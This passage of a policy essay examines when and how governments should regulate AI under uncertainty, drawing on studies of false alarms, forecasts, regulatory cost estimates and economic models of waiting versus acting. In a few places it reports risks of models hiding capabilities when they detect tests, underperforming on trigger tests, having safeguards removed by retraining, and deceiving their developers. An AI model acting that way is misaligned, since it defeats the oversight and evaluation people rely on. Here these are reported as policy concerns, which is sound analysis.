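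Hansen and Tickner's evidence does not establish their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. They started from 88 alleged false alarms and confirmed four, which measures how often such allegations were correct, not how often precautions prove needless. They did not count missed warnings in the same way, so they could not compare the two rates. Their list also omits NIH's 1976 rules, although the restrictions on ordinary recombinant DNA experiments would probably meet their definition of a false alarm. The closest entry, genetically modified organisms, is among the undecided cases.

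The result also depends heavily on the 32 undecided cases. If all of them turned out to be harmless, false alarms would rise from 5 to 41 per cent of the list. Among the cases classed as either a real risk or a false alarm, one in eight was a false alarm.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that the researchers classified many uncertain risks as real. He says they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and statistical links between an exposure and a disease as proven causes. This could hide false alarms. His criticism has some merit. For example, the researchers list the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food-safety agencies generally regard it as safe in normal amounts. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently but are confident that genuine false alarms are rare.

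A smaller study by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University gives a very different figure. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book of the same name, reports that he examined 31 public controversies over health from 1948 to 1971. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, so about 42 per cent were false alarms. Mazur took his cases from a list that the researcher Edward Lawless published in 1977, before the science on many of them had settled, so they were not chosen for being false alarms. He also counted warnings whether or not regulators acted on them.

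According to the review, the 1959 alarm over weedkiller on cranberries was false, but Hansen and Tickner put this "cranberry scare" among their undecided cases. Neither study's percentage should serve as a general rate, because Lawless's list covers only warnings that became public controversies.

Mazur also looked for signs that distinguish true warnings from false ones. Warnings that reached the press through ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Isolated warnings were also true more often than those that appeared amid other health scares, while the amount of publicity made no difference. According to the review, such odds are not a reliable guide to a single case. Judging a warning by its source would have worked well in 1925, when scientists at Yale and Harvard worried about lead, but poorly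 in 1974, when leading molecular biologists raised the alarm about their own work.

Hansen and Tickner also suggest that needless regulation does less lasting damage because people can catch it quickly. That was true of swine flu, but not of film censorship or the FCC's limits on mobile telephones. The European Environment Agency argues similarly that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, while the costs of failing to act are harder to see. But the losses from restricting mobile telephones were hidden, because people did not know what they were missing. A list of alleged hazards omits such losses, since nobody claimed in 1947 that mobile telephones were dangerous.

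### How well people forecast importance

In 1983 the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool published a study of early forecasts about the telephone. He and his colleagues collected predictions from the decades after 1876, compared them with what had happened, and asked why some were better than others. They found that the best forecasters had thought about the technology and its market together. In 1878 Bell described to investors a system of wires linking homes, shops and factories through a central office, and he needed to explain who would pay for it. William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, understood the device well but assumed that existing habits would not change. In 1879 he told a parliamentary committee that Britain had less need of the telephone than America because it had plenty of messengers and errand boys.

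AT&T's forecast for mobile telephones suggests that Pool's advice has limits, since the company had both engineers and market researchers and its forecast was still much too low. Pool also studied an invention that succeeded, and he could not show how many equally careful people had made confident forecasts about inventions that failed. His study is therefore better evidence about what good forecasts have in common than about how often the method works.

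Other researchers have scored whole lists of predictions. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they expected by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that fewer than half of the 100 had come true. About 80 per cent were correct in computers and communication, but half or fewer in every other field. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, later thought his method reasonable enough that repeating the assessment would add little.

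Albright's explanation is that computing equipment was already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. American officials had the same advantage with the internet in 1997. But mobile telephones belong to the same field, and forecasts of their use were among the worst. Kahn and Wiener only had to predict whether a technology would exist, and their list included pagers and perhaps pocket telephones. The FCC had to estimate how many people would buy mobile telephones, because it was deciding how many frequencies to set aside for them. A list that is 80 per cent right about what engineers will build may not help a regulator much to estimate demand.

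Extending a trend can also produce very bad forecasts. The programmer Dan Luu graded the predictions of several well-known futurists and scored Ray Kurzweil, who relies heavily on the assumption that exponential progress will continue, at 7 per cent. The AEC similarly assumed that reactor orders would keep rising, although unsustainably low early prices had encouraged the rise. Before extending a trend, a forecaster needs to know what is driving it and whether that can last.

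### Predicted and actual costs

Regulators also forecast what a rule will cost those who must obey it, and researchers can later compare that forecast with the actual cost. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson made this comparison for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules, most of them American, in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999). They looked for every rule that had both an official forecast and a detailed later study. They called a forecast accurate if the actual cost fell within its stated range or, when the forecast was a single figure, within 25 per cent of that figure.

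| Forecast | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of pollution or risk the rule would remove | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit removed | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

Officials overestimated total cost six times as often as they underestimated it, partly because some rules achieved less than planned. If half the factories ignore a rule, its total cost and its benefit may both be half the forecast. For the two main federal agencies in the sample, officials overestimated the cost per unit about as often as they underestimated it.

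Innovation explains many of the other overestimates. When Congress limited sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1990, analysts assumed that the cleaning equipment would remove 80 to 85 per cent of the gas, but it typically removed about 95 per cent. Industry had predicted costs of up to $1,500 a ton, but by early 1999 a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. Regulators underestimated innovation in refrigeration too. In 1986 nobody could make the chemical HFC-134a commercially, but from 1991 most new American car air conditioners used it instead of a chemical that damaged the ozone layer.

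Governments tend to make the opposite mistake with their own projects. Harrington and colleagues cite American weapons programmes and a study of railways in eight American cities, where officials underestimated costs and overestimated passenger numbers. They suggest that an agency and its contractors both want a project to go ahead, so neither has much reason to question a low cost estimate. A company facing regulation, by contrast, will complain loudly about a low estimate. Nuclear power fits this pattern, because the AEC was promoting the same reactors it was making forecasts about.

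In *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, Simpson (2011), an economist at the Environmental Protection Agency, questions how to interpret the finding that regulators overestimate costs. Simpson reviewed ten surveys and found that overestimates were more common than underestimates in all of them, but the surveys share some cases. For example, the White House budget office took nine of the studies in its full 2005 sample from Harrington and colleagues. The office had comparable figures for 40 rules and found 16 overestimates, 12 underestimates and 12 roughly accurate forecasts.

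Simpson's main objection is that an unbiased forecast, though right on average, can still be too high most of the time if a few rules turn out to be extremely expensive. Suppose that the cost per factory and the number of factories can each fall independently anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The total cost then averages ½ × ½ = ¼ but is below that about 60 per cent of the time, so a regulator who correctly forecasts the average will overestimate the cost more often than not.

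Averaging the ratio of predicted to actual cost is also misleading. If a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, the right forecast is 100. The ratio is then 100/50 = 2 in one case and 100/150 = ⅔ in the other. These average 1⅓, so the forecast looks a third too high even though it is right on average.

Simpson then tested for bias by fitting a line to the predicted and actual costs of 18 rules from four countries. If the forecasts were unbiased, the line should pass through zero with a slope of 1. The slope was 0.95, with a standard error of 0.08, and the intercept was close to zero. There was therefore no clear evidence of bias, although a moderate bias could easily go undetected in a sample of 18. The individual forecasts were often poor, with actual costs ranging from about one-eleventh of the forecast to nearly five times the forecast.

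Companies' own cost forecasts are worse. Simpson describes a 1997 study by Hart Hodges of twelve rules, for which most of the cost estimates came from the affected industries. All twelve estimates were too high, and eleven were more than double the later figure.

The EU's AI Act is an exception to the usual pattern because lawmakers found its burden heavier than expected. Much of that burden came from missing standards and delays in setting up supervisory authorities, which better equipment could not fix. The cost studies mostly cover rules on pollution and workplace hazards, where a company can often buy a cheaper machine or switch to another chemical. They are a weaker guide to rules that require companies to make a system fair or robust before anyone has agreed how to measure those qualities.

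Cost studies have their own selection problem, because researchers can measure the actual costs only of rules that a government adopted. If officials overestimate a rule's cost so badly that they abandon it, researchers cannot measure the error. Rules whose costs officials underestimated are more likely to go ahead, so the samples may understate how often regulators overestimate costs.

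## When to make AI rules under uncertainty

Officials cannot rely on forecasts of AI's importance, its risks or the cost of regulating it, but they can choose when to decide on rules. Postponing a decision that is hard to undo has a benefit, called the value of waiting, because better information may arrive before they commit. The same reasoning sometimes favours acting at once.

### The value of waiting

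Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, found that uncertainty about environmental damage can justify some restriction of the activities that cause it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument as a choice between preserving and developing a piece of land over two periods. Development is irreversible, and its later benefits become known only at the start of the second period.

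Suppose, for example, that in the second period development will be worth either 60 more than preservation or 40 less, with equal probability. An official who must decide today will approve it, because the expected gain is 10. An official who can wait will approve it only if it proves to be worth more than preservation, so the expected gain is half of 60, or 30. The value of waiting is the difference, 20. Building at once makes sense only if it earns at least 20 more in the first period than leaving the land alone.

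If D is the later gain from development, the general formula is:

value of waiting = average of max(D, 0) − max(average of D, 0)

The value of what officials learn by waiting can never be negative, since they can ignore it, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Fisher stresses that waiting has this value only if officials will learn from it and can still choose afterwards. The FCC, for example, did not learn from its long delay over mobile telephones.

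### Why it cuts both ways

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility that work in opposite directions. A power station cannot recover the money it spends on cleaning equipment, which is a reason to wait before requiring the equipment. But pollution that stays in the air or kills a forest may also be permanent, which is a reason not to wait.

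AI rules involve the same conflict. If the government repeals a rule, companies that designed their products around it cannot recover the expense. A government that postpones a rule can still regulate differently later, but it may be too late to prevent the harm, because a developer that has published a model's weights, or parameters, cannot recall the copies.

Pindyck also calculated how far uncertainty should raise the threshold for adopting a policy. In his simplest model, a government can pay a fixed, unrecoverable cost to stop emissions for good, and the harm from each unit of pollution rises and falls unpredictably. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, no upward trend in harm and a yearly volatility of 20 per cent, under his formula the government should wait until the harm is twice the level at which an ordinary cost-benefit test would justify acting.

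This model has no tipping point, because total harm rises in proportion to pollution. Adding a tipping point can reverse the advice. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes from a climate policy exercise that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while early action is better when learning is slow and a tipping point may be close. There is disagreement about how quickly people will learn about AI and how quickly AI will change.

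### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government has to decide what to do about a new kind of AI system. If it makes a strict rule early and the system would have been safe, the loss is 10. If it waits and the system is dangerous, the loss is 80. It can also monitor the system and make the rule only if it finds danger. Monitoring always adds a loss of 2 and catches the danger in time in 70 per cent of cases. For simplicity, assume that an early rule prevents all the harm, and so does catching the danger in time.

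If p is the chance that the system is dangerous, the expected losses are:

- rule early: 10(1 − p)
- wait: 80p
- monitor: 2 + 0.3 × 80p, or 2 + 24p

| Chance of danger | Rule early | Wait | Monitor | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 | Wait |
| 10% | 9.0 | 8.0 | 4.4 | Monitor |
| 30% | 7.0 | 24.0 | 9.2 | Rule early |

Waiting and monitoring have the same expected loss when 80p = 2 + 24p, which gives p = 2/56, or about 4 per cent. Monitoring and ruling early have the same expected loss when 2 + 24p = 10 − 10p, which gives p = 8/34, or about 24 per cent. Waiting is therefore best when p is below about 4 per cent, monitoring when p is between about 4 and 24 per cent, and ruling early when p is higher.

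If the government cannot monitor, it should wait when the chance of danger is below 11 per cent and make a rule when it is above. An official who put the chance at 5 per cent would oppose a rule, while a colleague who put it at 20 per cent would want one immediately. If monitoring is available, both should choose it, even though they still disagree about the danger.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) analyses a company's similar choice between deploying AI now, running a small pilot and waiting. It repeats a caution from earlier research that the chance to decide later has value only if the company has a credible right to act, its losses in the meantime are limited and it has a real decision to make. Likewise, the 70 per cent in the example must be the chance of both finding the danger and acting on it. If inspectors find 90 per cent of dangers but the legislature acts in time on only a third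 of those, monitoring works in 30 per cent of cases.

With that change, the expected loss from monitoring becomes 2 + 56p, so monitoring is the best choice only when p is between about 8 and 12 per cent. If monitoring works in fewer than 22.5 per cent of cases, it is never the best choice, and the government has to choose between an early rule and no rule. The case for monitoring AI therefore depends heavily on how quickly a government can respond to what it finds.

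### What drives the formal models

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model the same problem more fully in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back.

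In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years to arrive on average. Each quiet year is therefore mildly good news. Twenty of them reduce the chance to about 8 per cent, and forty reduce it to about 3 per cent. A sector should adopt the technology when

yearly gain > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

μ is the current chance that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is going to happen, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The last term adds up all the future damage and lost output.

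Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back, and that damage would be one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. Their formula gives only about 3 per cent adoption after 20 years, so most adoption comes late. If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years, so a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly.

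Two assumptions produce this odd result. The first is that damage grows with the technology's capability, so faster progress makes a disaster worse. The second is a discount rate of 4 per cent a year, barely more than the faster growth rate, so benefits in the distant future count almost as much as benefits today and little is lost by waiting. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster progress instead justifies faster adoption.

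A third assumption, which matters more for policy, is that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people about misuse or safe use, which would favour experiments in a few sectors. With mobile telephones, use was almost the only way to learn. Forty years is therefore a poor timetable for AI, but the argument for going slowly where harm would be large and permanent doesn't depend on the exact figure.

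Companies in the model adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but a single tax would slow all sectors without changing the order in which they adopt. Social media companies might still be among the first to adopt AI that spreads disinformation, because it profits them and mainly harms others. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a regulatory sandbox that lets low-risk sectors use the technology freely and makes the others wait until it has a safer record. The EU's list of high-risk uses follows similar logic, so a sandbox would have the same trouble with general-purpose models.

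In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for two ways of learning about a technology. People can scale it up and see what happens, which is risky, or let time pass, which delays the benefits. In their model, the company building the technology knows at least as much as the regulator, and it either ignores some of the harm or captures more than its share of the gains. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far the company may scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives.

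The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it ran the technology, using only what it knows. If the company goes as fast as the cap allows, the regulator gets the path it would have chosen. If the company goes more slowly, it presumably knows something worrying. The regulator would want to slow down too if it knew the same thing, because it cares more about harm than the company does. On average, the public therefore does at least as well as it would if the regulator ran the technology.

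Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other system of caps and taxes gives a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit, and that among systems with the same guarantee, it is the only one the regulator never has a reason to abandon later. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), their earlier paper, considered only learning by scaling up and recommended a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on experiments.

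Their result depends on the assumption that nobody can scale the technology back down. That assumption fits published weights better than a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can switch that model off. The result also depends on the regulator being able to measure scale and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be and who should set it. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in "giant AI experiments" looks premature in hindsight, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The absence of harm is weak evidence against a pause, as it is against any precaution for an unlikely danger. The point about learning is better, because a pause would have delayed some of what people learned.

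Koh and Sanguanmoo's model has only one company, whereas Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories racing through the period in which AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, the period lasts 18 months if the laboratories race, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If all three follow the same rule limiting how much computing power they may devote to research, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. If one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost.

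The 18 months and the 75 per cent are illustrative inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so Gan's results are not predictions. In his model, slowing down helps only because safety research continues in the meantime. If researchers learned nothing in the extra months, a longer transition could mean longer exposure to danger. His point about incentives is more robust. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so each laboratory still gains as much from going faster as it did before.

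### General law and restraint

Dickinson would leave most new technology to general law, such as the rules on negligence, contracts and fraud. His stories of past overreaction are weak evidence for this, but there is a stronger argument that doesn't depend on them. Judges rule on harms that have already happened, so they don't have to predict how many people will use AI in ten years, and later courts can refine their decisions as they see more cases. A legislature writing rules for a new technology has to guess how it will develop, and those rules tend to last. American agencies now often avoid changing rules because the procedures are so heavy. Large companies also have the most to gain from shaping technical rules. Dickinson accepts that new laws are sometimes sensible but thinks they should be "rare, modest, and general".

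*Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) gives a better historical example than most, from nuclear power. In the 1950s researchers were exploring dozens of reactor types. By 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and light-water reactors came to dominate the industry, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising for efficiency or safety. A rule intended to protect the public may have kept safer designs off the market. Bryan and Teodoridis would mostly make companies pay for harm after it happens, and restrict them beforehand only where the harm is specific, foreseeable and preventable.

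Liability works when victims can discover who harmed them, prove it and collect the money. The victims of leaded petrol could rarely have done any of this. The process can also be slow. Robust evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, but the tobacco companies reached their main settlement with the American states only in 1998, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

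Liability is weakest against a catastrophe. A company worth 50 that might cause damage of 1,000 can lose only 50, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to be careful. Judges' rulings can also become entrenched, as the ruling on film did for 37 years. Dickinson's argument is persuasive for fraud, defamation and faulty products, where courts see many similar cases and can correct themselves. For rare disasters and slow, hidden harms, courts may get no useful case until it is too late to prevent the damage.

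### Acting on incomplete evidence

Governor Newsom requested the California report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report, by Bommasani and colleagues, starts from what an international group of experts had called the "evidence dilemma". Rules based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, but a government that waits for stronger evidence may be unprepared.

They reply that evidence includes more than past harm. Nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. Tests, simulations and comparisons with other industries can also justify action. The evidence can change quickly. While they revised their draft between March and June 2025, evidence that AI might help novices make weapons grew stronger. They cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists.

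The report recommends measures close to monitoring in the worked example. Companies would publish more about their safety practices and report serious harms, outside researchers would test models, and the law would protect employees who reveal dangers. These measures cost less than a ban and produce the information needed for a later decision. The report also advises lawmakers to consider marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

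Bommasani and colleagues add that the opportunity to act may not last. In 1988 a student released a self-spreading program that disabled or slowed computers across the early internet, compromising 5 to 10 per cent of connected machines within a day. Researchers had been writing about such security weaknesses since the 1970s, but by the time the internet became commercial, its basic design was hard to change.

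The report's three main historical cases are internet security, tobacco and the oil companies' private research on climate change. All three are cases of missed warnings, so they make early action look better than a fairer sample would. Early rules can also become as entrenched as early designs. Both points support keeping the first rules light and easy to change, but they do little to justify collecting no information.

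In *A Moving Target*, Leicht supports transparency rules because they remain useful whichever direction AI takes, but he thinks they fall far short of what the problem requires. He also thinks it is politically weak to warn of a historic danger and then propose a few modest measures, because ambitious politicians prefer to champion a solution. Still, he concludes that nobody yet knows enough to write a comprehensive law. In 2025, he opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws, partly because governments might suddenly need to act.

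### Early binding rules where harm could be irreversible

Monitoring works only if someone notices the danger in time. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), gives several reasons to doubt that this will happen. Some dangerous abilities appear only after release, when users combine a model with other tools. Further training can remove a model's safeguards for as little as $200. An advanced model might recognise a test and hide what it can do, and Bommasani and colleagues report evidence that models can often detect tests. Someone could also steal a dangerous model before its developer has decided whether to release it. CFG therefore wants governments to define some systems as too risky to build and to require safety guarantees before development starts.

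This case is strong because the harm would be large and permanent. In the worked example, if monitoring still succeeds in 70 per cent of cases but the harm from undetected danger rises from 80 to 800, ruling early becomes the best choice once the probability of danger exceeds about 3 per cent, instead of 24 per cent. Someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely could therefore still reasonably want a binding rule. The ease of revising rules is little comfort, because no later correction could repair the harm from having waited.

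But if the rule also prevents people from developing valuable medicines, the loss when AI is safe might be 100 instead of 10. The government should then monitor until the chance of danger reaches about 29 per cent. A very large potential harm is enough to justify an immediate rule only if the loss from the rule is small by comparison.

A narrow rule is less likely to hold back useful work. In 1976 NIH could ban the cloning of genes for powerful toxins because it knew which experiments it wanted to stop, and most other research continued. The equivalent for AI might be a ban on training models specifically to design such toxins. A rule against dangerous general-purpose models is much harder to write, because developers cannot know exactly what a model will be able to do until they train it. If nobody knows how to provide the guarantee that CFG calls for, requiring it amounts to a ban.

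A broad ban could also block research that makes AI safer. Bryan and Teodoridis wrote in 2024 that more complex models might be easier to understand and control. Bommasani and colleagues describe later evidence of models deceiving their developers, which makes that less certain, but researchers needed those models to discover the problem.

### The tools of provisional rules

A provisional rule is one that lawmakers design to be revised, through an expiry date, a scheduled review or a stated trigger. It offers some early protection and keeps some of the benefit of waiting, but each of these three mechanisms can fail in a different way.

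An expiry date ends a rule unless the legislature renews it. This helps if the rule turns out to be useless, but a useful rule may lapse because the legislature is deadlocked. Legislators may also renew a rule out of habit, as Congress did with the liability cap for nuclear accidents. Who has to persuade the legislature to act after a rule lapses depends heavily on what the rule did. If it restricted a technology, the people who fear harm have to make the case, but if it permitted one, the company does, as the lead companies would have had to if their approval had expired.

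A scheduled review is easier to pass into law because nothing happens automatically, but this also means a government can publish the review and leave the rule alone. NIH could revise its guidelines every few months, but the heavy procedures Dickinson describes would make that difficult for many American agencies. A review can also come at the wrong time, just before an important advance.

Officials can change an adjustable threshold, such as the EU's for training compute, without passing a new law. They may still be slow to do so, companies will lobby over the number, and developers can stay just below it. The threshold fails more seriously when what it measures stops indicating danger, because changing the number won't fix that. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that officials be able to replace the measure itself.

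Incident reporting gives officials evidence from real use, which laboratory tests cannot fully replace. It works best for sudden, recognisable harms, and would have helped little with the slow poisoning from leaded petrol, which few doctors could recognise. Companies may report less if each report exposes them to a lawsuit. Report counts are also hard to interpret, because twice as many reports could mean twice the danger, twice as many users or a simpler reporting form. If the first serious incident is a catastrophe, incident reporting cannot prevent it.

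A trigger lets lawmakers pass a rule in advance that takes effect only when AI meets a stated condition. Leicht thinks triggers are elegant in theory but work poorly in practice. If the condition is vague, such as the judgment of an expert panel, companies cannot plan for it. If it is a precise test, a developer can train a model to underperform on it. Measures of actual effects, such as lost jobs, are harder to fake, but they may show the damage only after it has happened. He adds that politicians get little credit for a law that has not yet taken effect.

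A trigger based on the number of users avoids part of this problem, because a developer would find it harder to disguise how many people use its product than how well a model scores on a test. The number of users is a reasonable trigger for studying effects on the public, as leaded petrol's market share would have been, but it is a poor guide to whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

### Does AI move too fast for past experience?

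In the historical cases, correction took from sixteen months to nearly half a century. AI can change a great deal in even sixteen months. The EU took 32 months to correct its treatment of general-purpose models. At the pace that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls sixteenfold in that time. By late 2026, AI models could independently carry out programming projects lasting several days, which they could not do in early 2025 according to the experts whom Bommasani and colleagues cite.

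Yearly reviews could be too slow if AI develops as it does in Gan's scenario. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months, but AI gets only halfway through it in the first 15, and three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three. A review after one year would find AI less than halfway through, and the next would take place six months after the transition ended. Even NIH's later pace of one set of changes every three months would barely be fast enough.

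But AI's abilities can improve much faster than people put them to use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a newsletter essay, examines the view that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet, and that its large effects will take decades to arrive. If this view is right, governments will have time to revise many rules on jobs, schools and public services, as they did in the past. The argument applies less to misuse, because one person with a capable model can plan a cyberattack before the rest of the economy adopts AI.

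Past correction times are therefore a poor guide to how long governments can safely take. They are more useful for predicting how long governments will take, because many causes of delay were political and legal. Legislatures still have to negotiate, companies defend rules that suit them, and courts wait for someone to sue.

Faster AI development also does little to speed up evidence of slow harms. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if they turn out to damage learning. A new model may appear every few months, but researchers will still need years to learn how using one throughout secondary school affects a child.
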